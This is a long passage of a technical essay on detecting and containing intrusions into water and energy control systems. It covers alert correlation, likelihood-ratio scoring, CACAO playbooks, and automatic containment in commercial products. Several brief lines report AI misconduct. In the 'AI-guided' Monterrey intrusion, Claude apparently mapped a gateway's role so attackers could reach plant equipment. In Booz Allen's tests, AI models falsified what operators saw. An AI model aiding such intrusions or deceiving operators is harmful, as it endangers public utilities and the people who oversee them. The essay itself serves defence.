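| New connection from the gateway to a PLC | No | An alert from a passive OT sensor |
| Unexpected pump start or changed set point | No | A reading in the historian |

### From an office address to an OT asset

Correlation software collects such events, aligns their timestamps, matches accounts and addresses to machines, links the events in a graph, compares them with maintenance schedules and process readings, and scores the result. The following example, in which all times and records are invented, shows roughly how a defender could have applied these steps at Monterrey.

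The IT team already has the EDR alerts, directory logins and firewall log, and the OT team may have a passive sensor and the historian. The gateway's login log is easy to miss during collection because the IT team regards the gateway as plant equipment, while plant staff regard it as a server. Without that log, the password guesses may appear only as ordinary web traffic between two internal machines.

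Suppose the log does arrive, but the gateway's clock is seven minutes slow. The log puts the first failed login at 02:03, two minutes before the EDR software reported a suspicious program on an office computer at 02:05. The login attempt actually came at 02:10, after the program had started. Software can measure such an offset from an event that both machines record, such as a nightly backup. It should also record how uncertain the correction is. If the correction could be wrong by a minute, the order of two events thirty seconds apart is unknown, and no rule should depend on it.

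Next the software has to work out which machine each record refers to. Office computers often get a new network address when they reconnect, so the address the guesses came from at 02:10 may belong to somebody else's laptop by morning. The software must match the address to the machine that held it at 02:10. The gateway has one address on the office side and another on the control side. Unless an asset list records that both belong to the same machine, the IT and OT alerts will seem to concern two unrelated servers.

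The asset list also needs to include the gateway's purpose. With an entry such as "passes data to and from the SCADA server at level 2", a defender can recognise a few hundred failed logins as an attempt on OT. In Monterrey, Claude worked out the gateway's purpose from a network survey, but a defender's asset list should already include it.

Accounts need to be linked to equipment in the same way. If the directory shows that a vendor's account exists only to service the pumps at one station, the theft of its password on the office network points to one PLC.

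Vendors now sell products that link IT and OT signals. Dragos (2026) specifies that its monitoring platform combines passive listening, active queries to devices, imported files and links to other software. Combining these methods is sensible because a passive sensor cannot detect a device that never transmits. A buyer would still have to measure how many of the resulting matches are correct, because the specifications describe only the inputs.

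### Linking alerts in a graph: GraphWeaver

Once the records refer to known machines and people, software can link alerts that share something, such as a user account or a device. Each group of linked alerts is a candidate incident. The office alert and the failed logins at the gateway would form one group because both involve the same office computer.

*GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes in unusual detail how Microsoft did this for its customers. The system is part of Microsoft Defender XDR, a product that gathers alerts from computers, email, user accounts and cloud services. Every few minutes, it compares the latest 35 minutes of alerts with those of the previous 72 hours. It can link two alerts from the same organisation if they share one of 17 kinds of item and fall within that item's time limit. The limit is 72 hours for an email campaign, 24 hours for a user account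 or device, and only 8 hours for an internet address, presumably because an address is weaker evidence of who was using it.

These limits apply to each pair of alerts, not to the whole incident. An intrusion like DarkSide's, which lasted eight days in Colonial's network, could still appear as a single incident if the same account caused an alert every day, but a weekend without alerts would split it into separate incidents.

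Many of the potential links are worthless. A common file name can join thousands of harmless computers, so GraphWeaver keeps links through file names only when threat intelligence ties the file to something malicious. A worse failure is a "black hole", Freitas and Gharib's term for an incident that includes nearly every alert in the organisation. Customers' own rules produce almost half of all alerts, and some fire thousands of times a day. GraphWeaver therefore lets a rule's alerts join those of other rules only if the rule produces fewer than 20 alerts a day and less than 6% of the organisation's total. It also limits how many different accounts, devices or files the alerts may name, usually to four of each kind.

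The last stage removes redundant links. If ten alerts all share one device, there are 45 possible pairs, but nine links are enough to connect all ten. A standard minimum spanning tree algorithm finds such a set. Microsoft's earlier method stored 7.4 times as many links.

According to Freitas and Gharib, 99% of the links were correct, and the share of incidents that contained only one alert fell by 7%. Both worked at Microsoft, and the accuracy figure comes from customer feedback and Microsoft researchers' review of thousands of links. The product makes billions of links a month, so nobody could check more than a tiny fraction. The figure also covers only the links the system made, not those it missed.

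If each link between alerts has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, an incident of ten alerts has nine links and a 91% chance that all of them are correct. With fifty alerts, the chance falls to 61%. One wrong link can pull an uncompromised server into the incident, such as a water utility's SCADA server, and Freitas and Gharib warn that false correlations can lead to action against harmless devices.

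GraphWeaver also determines only whether two alerts belong together, not whether either is malicious, so it can correctly link two false alarms about the same laptop. None of the 17 kinds of item is specific to OT. A device or an address may represent a gateway, but no kind covers a PLC program, a set point or the type of command that a machine sent. If a utility fed OT alerts into such a system through its own rule, a noisy new sensor might exceed twenty alerts a day, and the system would then stop joining the sensor's alerts to those from IT.

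### Schedules, process readings and the score

A linked group of alerts may still come from a contractor's legitimate work, so the software or an analyst looks for a work order. If the utility has booked the gateway's vendor for maintenance between 02:00 and 04:00, a few failed logins from the vendor's usual machine during those hours probably mean somebody mistyped a password. The work order should lower suspicion but not remove it, because an intruder who has read the maintenance emails also knows the schedule.

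Process readings provide evidence that is independent of both networks' login records. If the invented utility's historian shows a pump starting at 4 metres instead of the usual 3, somebody changed the setting or gave a manual command, or the level sensor is wrong. Any of these justifies a call to the control room. An investigation can also start from a reading like this and work back into IT. Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, built a method that starts from an anomaly in the physical process and determines whether it has a malicious cause.

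The score should combine all this, and likelihood ratios are the clearest way to see how. The likelihood ratio of a signal is

probability of the signal during an attack ÷ probability of the same signal during harmless activity

A signal that appears in 50% of attacks and 1% of harmless cases has a ratio of 50. A signal equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and is worthless, however alarming it looks. To use the ratios, one starts from the base rate, meaning how common attacks are before any signal appears, and writes it as odds. If the signals are independent, the rule is

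odds after the signals = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose the invented utility's remote-access server handles about 10,000 logins a year, and one of them is hostile. The starting odds are then about 1 to 10,000. Three signals may accompany a login, with these illustrative frequencies:

- The EDR software reports password theft on the user's laptop: 50% of attacks, 1% of harmless logins, ratio 50.
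- The directory service marks the account as risky: 60% and 3%, ratio 20.
- The server contacts a PLC with no work order on file: 80% and 8%, ratio 10.

The ratios multiply to 10,000, which exactly cancels the starting odds. With all three signals present, the odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The probability is this low despite three good signals because harmless logins are so much more common than hostile ones.

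Suppose the directory service gets much of its information from the EDR software. It then marks the account as risky largely because of the password-theft alert, even when that alert is false. The risky-account mark appears in perhaps 20% of harmless logins with a false EDR alert, not 3%, and in 80% of attacks with an EDR alert. Given an EDR alert, the mark's ratio is therefore 80 ÷ 20, or 4.

| Evidence so far | Odds and probability if independent | Odds and probability if the risky-account mark largely repeats the EDR alert |
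|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 (0.01%) | 1 to 10,000 (0.01%) |
| EDR alert | 1 to 200 (0.5%) | 1 to 200 (0.5%) |
| Risky-account mark added | 1 to 10 (9%) | 1 to 50 (2%) |
| PLC contact added | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 5 (17%) |

Software that assumes the signals are independent will report 50% when the right answer is 17%. Harmless logins that show all three signals occur about 1.6 times a year, rather than once in four years as independence would imply. The analyst sees three alerts from three products and has little reason to suspect that two of them came from one observation.

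News coverage of Monterrey has the same weakness. SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine and a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, titled *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, all describe the AI-guided approach to OT. All three rely on Dragos' analysis, which relied on the material that Gambit found, so together they provide little more evidence than any one of them.

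The base rate causes as much difficulty as dependence, because few water utilities have suffered enough intrusions to know theirs. If the true starting odds are 1 to 100,000, the three independent signals give a 9% probability of intrusion. At 1 to 1,000, they give 91%. A utility that cannot tell which odds are right should use the score to rank incidents and be wary of reading it as a probability. The score needed to justify containment depends on what the action would interrupt.

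Requiring all three signals does not solve the problem either. In the version of the example where the signals are independent, only 24% of hostile logins would show all three (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8), so the rule would miss about three-quarters of attacks. A score can still use two signals out of three, but it describes a single moment and does not track an intruder's progress over time.

### What defeats correlation

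These calculations assume that a sensor exists. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, an article on Dragos' 2026 annual review, reports that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring. In the independent case, the login with an EDR alert and a risky-account mark has a 9% probability of being an attack. If a working OT sensor sees no unplanned contact with a PLC, the probability falls to about 2%, because the sensor would have shown such contact in 80% of attacks. If there is no sensor, the probability stays at 9%. A dashboard that displays "no OT alerts" in both situations could lead the operator to relax when there is no sensor, so the software should mark unmonitored segments as unknown.

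In a statement carried by CIO Influence, Dragos says that organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained OT ransomware in 5 days on average, against 42 across the industry. Dragos calls this proof that mature detection goes with successful response. That may be so, but organisations that pay for comprehensive monitoring probably also have more staff, better backups and rehearsed plans, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from those of the sensors. Five days is also a long time compared with the hours in Monterrey. Not every plant can add sensors freely, either, since, as SANS points out, safety, stability and old equipment limit what defenders can see in OT.

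The damage from a poor asset list is harder to notice. SecureWorld describes ransomware cases that companies classed as "IT-only" because the affected machines ran Windows, although those machines hosted SCADA software or engineering workstations. An automatic system with the same list would mistake a SCADA server for an office computer within seconds, and would isolate the server if it was authorised to isolate office computers.

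When several people share an account, a login doesn't show which of them used it. On the evening of 27 March 2019, a former employee of a rural water district in Ellsworth County, Kansas, used his phone to log in to the treatment plant with a shared password that nobody had changed after he left. He shut down the treatment process and turned off a filter. The utility said its customers' drinking water was unaffected. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the case from public sources and lists 56 observable traces of the techniques he used before the shutdown, 48 of them highly perceivable. Yet the report considers it unlikely that anyone would have flagged the login as malicious, because several authorised people used the same account and the remote-access program was part of normal business.

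Both findings can be true, because a log may record the login clearly and still contain nothing to distinguish it from a colleague's. With individual accounts, software could have compared the name with the list of current staff, and a login by someone who had left would have had a very high likelihood ratio. Because the account was shared, the only clues were the hour, the unfamiliar phone and the unscheduled shutdown. The shutdown was the strongest clue, but by then the plant had stopped. The 48 traces should also be treated with some caution, because Idaho National Laboratory counts logs that the plant would probably have generated and does not know whether the plant kept them.

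Legitimate engineering work is the hardest of these problems because it may look the same as an intrusion in the network traffic. An engineer diagnosing a fault copies the configuration from a controller, and so does an intruder learning how the plant works. Dragos (2026), in a briefing for manufacturers, describes one group it tracks whose copying of configurations looks like troubleshooting, and another whose scans of variable-frequency drives, which set the speed of motors, look like a routine inventory. If half of all intruders and half of all visiting engineers copy a configuration, the likelihood ratio is 1, and collecting more of the same traffic will not raise it. Telling them apart requires information from outside the network, found in a work order or in the memory of whoever let the contractor in.

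The same briefing states that 30% of Dragos' incident cases began with somebody noticing that "something is wrong", and that 82% of organisations lack criteria for when an operational anomaly should start a cyber investigation. Dragos' *Launched* explains that the company's annual figures come from its platform, incident cases and consulting work, so they describe the organisations it deals with and may not hold for a small utility that has never hired it. Such a utility could write a first criterion without buying anything: if a set point changes and there is no work order, the operator phones the engineer, and if the engineer didn't make the change, the next call goes to the security contractor.

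## Writing a containment action in advance: the MOSAICS programme and machine-readable playbooks

The phone call about an unexplained set point is a response procedure that fits on one page. In 2018 the US Department of Defense set out to turn longer procedures of this kind into software for the power, water and fuel systems that its missions depend on. It named the programme MOSAICS, for More Situational Awareness for Industrial Control Systems. According to the department's *MOSAICS* (2019), a sheet for possible suppliers, the finished tools would let defenders "semi-autonomously identify, respond to, and recover from" attacks.

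The programme's published test results cover only identification. A public standard for playbooks is more instructive about response, because anyone who uses it has to write down things that an experienced engineer would already know.

### What MOSAICS built and tested

The idea for MOSAICS dates from early 2016, according to *More Situational Awareness for Industrial Control Systems (MOSAICS)* (Scalco and Simske, 2020). Two combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations, wanted a way to defend the infrastructure they relied on. Sandia National Laboratories and the Navy's facilities engineers proposed MOSAICS. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), Idaho National Laboratory and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory joined them, and a Navy cyber centre in Charleston managed the technical work. A defence scheme for demonstrating new technology funded the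 programme. Such projects have two to four years to deliver a prototype, according to IACD's briefing on the programme, *More Situational Awareness for Industrial Control Systems (MOSAICS)* (2018).

The team mostly connected products that were already on sale. The combined system records a baseline of the control network, then watches for changes in its equipment, connections or status and raises alerts. According to *MOSAICS*, a Sandia briefing by Cole (2020), the system then offers possible courses of action and "users take action based on recommendations". A person was therefore involved in every response in this design. Cole does not list the individual actions or say who could approve them.

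For orchestration, the team used Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), a framework created for IT. Scalco, who was the programme's lead systems engineer at the Navy centre, and Simske acknowledge that this choice assumes an approach that can handle the complexity of IT can also handle that of OT. That seems half right. Software can send a command to a firewall in the same way whether the firewall protects an office or a pumping station, but someone has to understand the pump to know what the command will interrupt.

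The main test was a five-day Navy assessment at a base in San Diego, which GovCIO Media's *Navy Pioneers OT Cybersecurity with New Prototype* dates to August 2021. Johns Hopkins APL (2022) reports that MOSAICS monitored a network of 3,000 nodes while testers launched 17 attacks against a simulated control station. The targets ranged from servers and engineering workstations to electrical relays. MOSAICS detected all 17 attacks, with fewer than 1% false positives.

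The 100% detection rate is a good result, but it comes from only 17 attacks. A system that detects 84% of attacks would still catch all 17 about one time in twenty, even if the testers' attacks were typical of real ones. The false-positive figure is harder to interpret because Johns Hopkins APL does not say what it is a percentage of. If 1% of alerts were false, an operator would hardly notice. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of the nodes each day, there would be 30 false alarms daily. APL also led the system's development, so it is reporting on a customer's test of its own work.

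During the assessment, a contractor arrived unannounced and began installing components in the base's electrical system without authorisation. MOSAICS flagged the work as a possible cyberattack. Harley Parkes, who led the design at APL, regards this as the best demonstration of the system's value. That is a reasonable view of its value for detection, since somebody on the base needed to know about the work. But the incident also shows a risk of automatic containment. Software with permission to isolate unknown equipment would have acted while the contractor was partway through the work, and whether that was safe would have depended on how far he had got.

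Franklin, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe the demonstration in *Supporting Automated Monitoring, Event Detection, and Response with Visualization* as showing how existing tools can respond automatically to potential incidents, so some automatic response may have run in the demonstration environment. But in the same year, APL still described automated response as something for the future and said that autonomy would require trust. Neither source gives a response time or the number of mistaken actions.

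The Navy licensed MOSAICS for another year and looked for money to install it at more bases. Since then the programme has been influential mainly as a specification. *Eye on the Grid* (Ghiringhelli, 2025), an article from the Navy centre's own press office, reports that the Department of Defense added the MOSAICS framework to its cybersecurity reference architecture in about 2023. In March 2025 the department was considering it for the building code that governs all military facilities. A building code could require sensors and isolation points in a new pumping station, where they are much cheaper to install than in an old one, but it could not determine when software may use them.

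### CACAO and OpenC2

An engineer can follow a written instruction to "cut off the vendor if it is safe", but before software can follow it, someone must specify which measurements count as safe and what to do if one is missing.

CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a format for writing that down. The standards body OASIS approved the current version in November 2023. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (Jordan and Thomson) describes a playbook as a structured text file made up of steps. An action step names the agent that carries out a command and usually the target the command acts on. Each step can point to one next step if it succeeds and another if it fails. Other kinds of step test a condition, repeat a loop, run several branches at once or call another playbook.

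The agent can be a firewall, a program or a person. One command type, "manual", is for instructions that a person carries out, so a person can be in the loop for one action and on the loop for another in the same playbook. A playbook author who wants the duty engineer to approve a block adds a manual step before it.

A playbook also has properties like those of a permission. It identifies its creator and can include the dates between which it is valid. Its author can assign an impact score from 0 to 100 for how much the playbook might disrupt the organisation. Jordan and Thomson suggest 1 for an investigation that changes nothing, and a higher score for a playbook that changes firewalls. The score depends on the author's judgement, so one utility could score a firewall change 10 and another could score the same change 60.

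OpenC2 (Open Command and Control), another OASIS standard, defines individual commands, each of which pairs an action with a target, for example "deny" with a particular network connection. If two manufacturers' firewalls both accept OpenC2, a utility can replace one with the other and keep most of its playbook. CACAO playbooks can contain OpenC2 commands, but also ordinary scripts and calls to a product's own web interface, which tie the playbook to that product. OASIS's *Example of CACAO with OpenC2*, a message to the developers of OpenC2, expresses regret that the first CACAO specification allowed OpenC2 commands but contained no example of one.

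A common format lets organisations share playbooks, but Jordan and Thomson expect most shared playbooks to need changes before another organisation can run them. The need for changes is even greater in OT. If a government agency published a sound playbook for closing a vendor's connection, every utility would still have to work out the tank levels at which it could safely close that connection.

### Closing the vendor's connection

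At the invented water utility, the pump vendor reaches the main pumping station's PLC through the remote-access server in the buffer network. The utility lends the vendor a laptop with EDR software on it. A playbook for closing this connection might run as follows, with all figures illustrative:

1. Trigger: the correlation software finds three signals around one login by the vendor. The EDR software reports password theft on the laptop, the directory service marks the account as risky, and the remote-access server contacts the PLC with no work order on file.
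2. Check on the permission: the software confirms that the playbook is within its dates, that nobody has revoked it, and that no other containment action is active at this station.
3. Check on the process: the software reads the tank level and the pump's mode. It continues only if the readings are less than 30 seconds old, the tank is between 3 and 4.5 metres, and the PLC has the pump under automatic control. Otherwise it blocks nothing, rings the duty engineer and shows the control-room operator a button that applies the same block.
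4. Action: the firewall in the buffer network ends the vendor's session and refuses new traffic from the remote-access server to that PLC. The directory service disables the vendor's account. Traffic between the SCADA server and the PLC continues.
5. Confirmation: within a minute, the passive sensor must show that the vendor's traffic has stopped, and the SCADA server must still be receiving readings. If the readings have stopped, the firewall removes the block at once.
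6. Notification: as the block begins, the software rings the duty engineer and shows the operator what it has blocked, why, and until when. The operator phones the vendor.
7. Time limit: the software rings the engineer again after three hours. After four hours the block lapses, unless the engineer has renewed it.
8. Reversal: the operator can remove the block at any time from a console that does not use the blocked path. The vendor's account stays disabled until the IT contractor has given it a new password, even if the block has lapsed.

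The fifth step is needed because CACAO leaves the definition of success to each product. A firewall may report success as soon as it accepts a new rule, even though an existing session stays open. The log would then show a completed containment while the intruder was still connected to the PLC.

The four-hour limit is easy to get wrong because the "timeout" property of a CACAO step only sets how long the software waits before treating the step as failed, and does not reverse the step. To end the block, the playbook's author has to write a separate step that removes the rule after a delay of 14,400,000 milliseconds. If the computer running the playbook crashes during those four hours, the rule stays in place. Where the firewall supports rules that expire by themselves, the utility should use one, because the block will then end even if that computer fails.

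Revocation has a similar gap. A playbook's creator can permanently mark it as revoked, but the specification does not define how software should handle a revoked playbook. Before relying on the second step, the utility should revoke a harmless playbook and check whether its own product still runs it.

### How sure the software has to be

In the correlation example, these three signals gave a 17% probability of an attack, after allowing for the overlap between the first two, so about five out of six such alarms would be false. Whether that probability is high enough to justify a containment action depends on how much disruption the action would cause.

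Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *C* the cost of acting wrongly, and *L* the loss averted by acting rightly. On average, acting saves *p* × *L* and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. It is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Here *L* is the harm that containment prevents minus the harm it causes by interrupting operations. The earlier inequality for Colonial Pipeline counted the cost of stopping whether or not an intruder was in OT. Replacing *L* with *H* − *C* makes the two rules the same.

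Suppose a successful attack on the station would cost the utility $2 million more than any of the following actions. The amounts are illustrative.

| Action | Cost if wrong (*C*) | Threshold | At a probability of 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the vendor's account for an hour | $2,000 | 0.1% | Act |
| Close the vendor's connection | $40,000 | 2% | Act |
| Cut the SCADA server off from every PLC | $1.5 million | 43% | Do not act |

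The same evidence justifies closing the remote connection but not cutting plant control. Over a year, the three signals would accompany about 1.6 harmless logins and 0.32 hostile ones. Taking either action every time would avert $640,000 in losses, but the mistakes would cost about $64,000 for closing the connection and $2.4 million for cutting plant control.

The rule also helps when the base rate is uncertain. If hostile logins were ten times rarer than the example assumes, the probability would fall from 17% to 2%, and the expected benefit of closing the connection would only just match the expected harm. A utility can therefore approve this action without a precise estimate of the base rate. Hostile logins would have to be nearly four times as common as assumed to justify cutting plant control, so a utility should want good evidence that they are before approving that action.

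Less disruptive actions can start earlier. The EDR alert alone gives a probability of 0.5%, which is enough to justify the one-hour suspension. The first two signals together give 2%, which is the threshold for closing the connection. A utility that worries more about speed than about annoying its vendor could reasonably close it at that point.

Delay lowers *L*. If the block arrives too late in half of all real attacks, it averts only $1 million on average, and the threshold rises to about 4%, still far below 17%.

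If an action could injure someone, the utility should exclude it from the playbook rather than put a dollar figure for the injury in the formula, since that figure would mostly reflect the wishes of whoever chose it.

### The same action in a different plant state

An average can also hide a rare, very large loss. Suppose a mistaken closing costs $20,000 on 99 nights out of 100, for a delayed repair and an engineer's overtime, and $2.02 million on the other night. The average is still $40,000, so the threshold doesn't change.

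On the hundredth night, the vendor might really be at work. The vendor has stopped the pump and switched it to manual control for a remote test, so the PLC will not start it when the tank falls to 3 metres. Somebody forgot the work order, so the software closes the connection during the test, and the vendor can no longer restart the pump. The operator still could, but if nobody notices, the tank drains and the town loses its water.

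The check on the pump's mode sends this case to a person. It also halves the average cost of the remaining mistakes, to $20,000. Adding the check takes only a few lines of text and is worth more here than a better detector.

But an intruder can exploit the check by switching the pump to manual, which would disable the automatic block just as it does during the vendor's test, so a failed check has to alert someone. The readings may also be false, since the AI models in Booz Allen's tests altered what operators saw, and the check covers only conditions its author thought of. Scalco and Simske argue that a control system has to be classified at the time of operation because its state and context keep changing. They are right about the problem, but an engineer still has to supply the list of states to look for.

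### Plants that change after sign-off

In March the radio link from the hilltop tank fails, and a contractor routes the level reading through the remote-access server until a new part arrives. When the part arrives, other jobs take priority and the temporary route stays in place. In July the playbook blocks traffic from that server to the pump's PLC, exactly as approved, which also cuts off the tank level reading.

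An expiry date limits how old an approval can be. With a six-month limit, the control engineer would have had to review the arrangement by September, two months too late in this case. Shorter limits catch more changes but produce more paperwork. Scalco and Simske put the replacement cycle of such equipment at 20 years or more, so a six-month limit means at least 40 renewals, and by the tenth the engineer may be signing out of habit. If the playbook expires, the utility also loses automatic containment until someone renews it.

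A better arrangement is to suspend the playbook whenever the firewall, the PLC program or the network map changes, until the control engineer has checked it. This works for recorded changes. Baseline monitoring like that of MOSAICS can help with unrecorded ones, such as the contractor's in San Diego, because a new path on the network can also suspend the playbook. But Scalco and Simske point out that it is hard to know what normal looks like if malicious software was already present when the baseline was recorded.

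The approved text can also change. A CACAO playbook can carry a digital signature, which lets software detect any alteration made after the operations manager signed. The signature does not fix the contents of a second playbook that the first one calls. If the call does not name a version, the software uses the latest one available to it. A well-intentioned revision to the second playbook can therefore change what the operations manager's approval permits without altering the signed file. Naming the version in every call prevents this.

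### Approved actions that collide

Suppose that, after the July incident, the utility repairs the radio link and adds a fibre link as a backup for sending the tank level. One playbook may close the radio link if it carries unexpected commands, and a second may close the fibre link if a sensor reports a scan. Each playbook is safe by itself because the other link remains, but if both run, the pump's PLC no longer receives the tank level.

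Checking such combinations in advance soon becomes impractical. Twenty approved actions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the result of each check may depend on the state of the plant.

The playbook for the vendor's connection uses the simplest protection, a cap of one containment action per station at a time. The cap rules out every combination of actions, so the utility doesn't need to know which ones are dangerous, but harmless ones are prevented too. An intruder can exploit this by triggering a minor block first and then using the other path. The cap works only if a single program counts all the actions, because an EDR product and a firewall from different suppliers may each stay within a cap of one and together take two actions. The utility could let a person override the cap, but that would bring back the delay of finding that person.

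Sometimes several actions have to happen together. Jordan and Thomson give the example of an attack on OT in which responders must release air, steam or water pressure simultaneously. CACAO has a parallel step for this, but software that cannot run steps in parallel may run them in sequence if the desired outcome is the same. That is obviously true of a phone call and an email, but only a process engineer can tell whether it is true of opening two relief valves. Jordan and Thomson also advise playbook authors to consider writing steps that roll back the other branches if one fails.

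### Actions that nobody can undo

CACAO treats most containment as temporary. A mitigation playbook quarantines a machine, a remediation playbook cleans it, and then the quarantine ends. This approach suits office computers well and firewall rules fairly well, but it suits a drained tank or a spoiled chemical batch badly. Similarly, a rollback step can close the relief valve again but can't restore the steam already released.

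For a small water utility, the right policy is to approve only reversible actions in advance. Rehearsal then shows whether an action really is reversible. In a quarterly test of the vendor playbook, the operator might discover, before a real incident, that the console for removing the block needs a password from the server that the utility has just cut off.

But a utility chooses safe conditions for a rehearsal, so it reveals little about the same action during a burst main or a pump test. The utility also cannot rehearse an irreversible action in full without causing the damage, so it would need a simulator or a spare station, which few small utilities have.

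Reversible actions can have irreversible effects. The operator can delete a firewall rule in seconds, but if the rule has blocked the tank-level reading from reaching the pump for three hours, the water is already lost. Reversibility therefore depends partly on how long the action lasts, and its time limit should be shorter than the time the process can safely run without the connection. That may be weeks for an ordinary vendor connection but less than an hour for a tank-level reading.

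Refusing every irreversible action is also risky, because an attack can do permanent damage, such as wrecking a pump. But a 17% suspicion about a login is much weaker grounds for drastic action than a measurement that crosses a safety system's trip limit.

### Attacks that fit no trigger

The vendor's technician leaves the utility's laptop at home and logs in from a private one that an intruder has already taken over. The private laptop has no EDR software that reports to the utility, so the first of the three signals never arrives and the playbook never starts. The playbook's author had reasonably assumed that the vendor would use the laptop provided.

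The utility can add a trigger for this case once someone has thought of it, but nobody knows how many more such cases there are. Scalco and Simske suggest estimating the unknown problems in software by thoroughly examining a given share of the code, counting the problems found, and scaling that number to the whole. If a tenth of the code contains three problems, the whole probably contains about thirty. The method could work for playbooks too, but it counts only problems that a reviewer recognises on sight. Scalco and Simske also recommend attacks by experienced testers, who may try things that the playbook's author would not.

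Broader triggers catch more unforeseen attacks. For example, the software could react to any unexplained set-point change, whatever preceded it. But by then an intruder would already have interfered with the process. Such changes also have more harmless explanations, so the probability of an attack may not reach even the low threshold for closing a connection. The utility could reasonably have this trigger only call the duty engineer, who can then use the button from the third step to apply the same tested block, regardless of how the suspicion arose.

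## Automatic containment in commercial products and in the Polish energy attack of December 2025

The invented water utility wrote every condition for closing its vendor's connection, but an organisation can also buy automatic containment for which the manufacturer has already set many of the triggers. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption isolates computers and suspends accounts, mostly in offices, while Nozomi Arc blocks malicious files on OT computers. Some of the best public evidence on such software comes from outside these two companies. On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to destroy data at a Polish heat and power plant, and endpoint software stopped their program on more than 100 computers. The same day, the attackers disabled controllers, which had no such protection, at about 30 wind and solar sites.

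### Microsoft Defender's attack disruption

Attack disruption needs more evidence than an antivirus program, which can block a file because it matches one known threat. According to Microsoft, Defender first joins signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single high-confidence incident, the kind of grouping that GraphWeaver performs. It then identifies the computers and accounts that the attacker controls and acts against them. The rule is built in, whereas the customer writes the rule in a SOAR playbook. It also relies partly on AI models, so the person accountable for the containment can't inspect it beforehand.

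The evidence also depends on what the customer has installed. If a detection uses a signal from Microsoft's cloud-application monitor, a customer without that product doesn't get the detection.

Defender can respond in several ways, and they differ mainly in which machine does the blocking:

| Action | What does the blocking | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Defender on the compromised computer | Cuts nearly all its traffic except the link to Defender |
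| Contain a device | Defender on the other computers | They refuse traffic to and from the suspect machine |
| Contain a network address | Defender on the other computers | They refuse traffic linked to a machine that Defender may not manage |
| Contain a user | Defender on the other computers | Restricts the account's logins, file sharing and remote commands, and can end its sessions |
| Disable a user | The directory service | Suspends the account |

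trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* points out that containing a device needs no software on the suspect machine, because its neighbours enforce the block. In an office, the suspect may be a forgotten laptop. In a control room it may be a PLC. If Defender judged a PLC's address to be malicious, a SCADA server that runs Defender might refuse the PLC's readings, and the operators would lose sight of a pump on which nobody had installed any security software. Nothing in the mechanism rules this out unless the utility has excluded the address.

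Defender has a milder response for some important servers. On a directory server, for example, it restricts only the network functions that an attacker is using and leaves the essential ones running (AvivSharon, 2025, *Automatic attack disruption*). It chooses the restrictions by the server's role. The source's examples are all ordinary IT roles, so the utility would have to find out which functions Defender would leave running on a SCADA server.

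### Exclusions, approval and release

Microsoft described user containment as "on by default" when it introduced the feature in 2023, so a company may have pre-authorised this action without anyone deciding to. A customer has to open a support case to opt out of attack disruption entirely, and still receives the alerts after opting out.

Customers can more easily exempt particular assets. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* covers user accounts, groups of devices, and network addresses or ranges. For a group of devices, an administrator chooses an automation level. Microsoft's configuration instructions state that the levels labelled "Semi" still allow attack disruption to act without manual approval. An administrator could easily assume otherwise, because the strictest "Semi" level requires approval for all remediation actions. Only the level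 called "No automated response" exempts the group, and it also stops automated investigation of its devices.

A small water utility with Defender on its control-room computers should probably put the SCADA server and the operator displays in such a group. It should also exclude the PLCs' addresses and any account that an automatic plant task uses to log in. Wrongly isolating an operator display can do more harm than responding slowly to a real infection. Automatic isolation is limited to workstations, but this may not protect an operator display, which may be an ordinary Windows computer. Exclusions do weaken protection, and Microsoft's advice against them for that reason is sound in an office.

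When Defender acts, it labels the affected accounts and devices on the incident's page. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can release a device or re-enable an account there, or from the Action center, which lists automatic and manual actions together. This suits a security team with the console open, but a control-room operator who notices a blank display at night may have neither the console nor permission to use it.

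Other automation can accidentally undo the containment. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly re-enables the accounts of all active employees, including any that Defender has just suspended. A SANS paper reported in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) also warns that an attacker could, under certain conditions, turn the automatic response against a company's own user accounts.

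### The 128 seconds and the 99% precision

Microsoft illustrates automatic isolation with an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first detection, without requiring any action from QNET's security team.

According to Microsoft's timeline, Defender spent 102 of the 128 seconds, about four-fifths, correlating the alerts and choosing the response, then 14 starting it and 12 completing it. That is still much faster than waking an engineer. However, the 128 seconds are counted from detection, and Microsoft's account is inconsistent about how long the attack had already been running. In the timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, but in a table of techniques, this happened at about 09:23:20, the moment of detection. If the timeline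 is right, the malicious code could have been running for as much as 53 minutes before detection.

Microsoft also says that it isolates devices only when it can maintain 99% precision. Precision is the share of actions that hit a real attack, so one isolation in a hundred would hit a harmless computer. The figure doesn't show how many attacks Defender misses, and it may not hold for every customer. In a hypothetical group of customers, Defender might isolate 99 compromised computers and one harmless one. In a second group with as much harmless activity but a tenth of the attacks, it would isolate about ten compromised computers for every harmless one, and precision would fall to 91%. Precision could be even lower at a plant where engineers' ordinary work resembles an intrusion.

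Both figures come from Microsoft, which chose the QNET case and presents it with praise from the chief information officer of QNET's parent group. Microsoft doesn't explain who judged whether each isolation was correct, and no independent test of either figure appears to have been published.

### Nozomi Arc's three modes

Nozomi Networks sells OT monitoring products, including Arc, a sensor that runs directly on computers such as engineering workstations. Arc only monitored these computers until Nozomi added automatic blocking, which SiliconANGLE's *Nozomi Networks brings automated threat prevention to OT environments with Arc update* (2025) dates to 28 October 2025.

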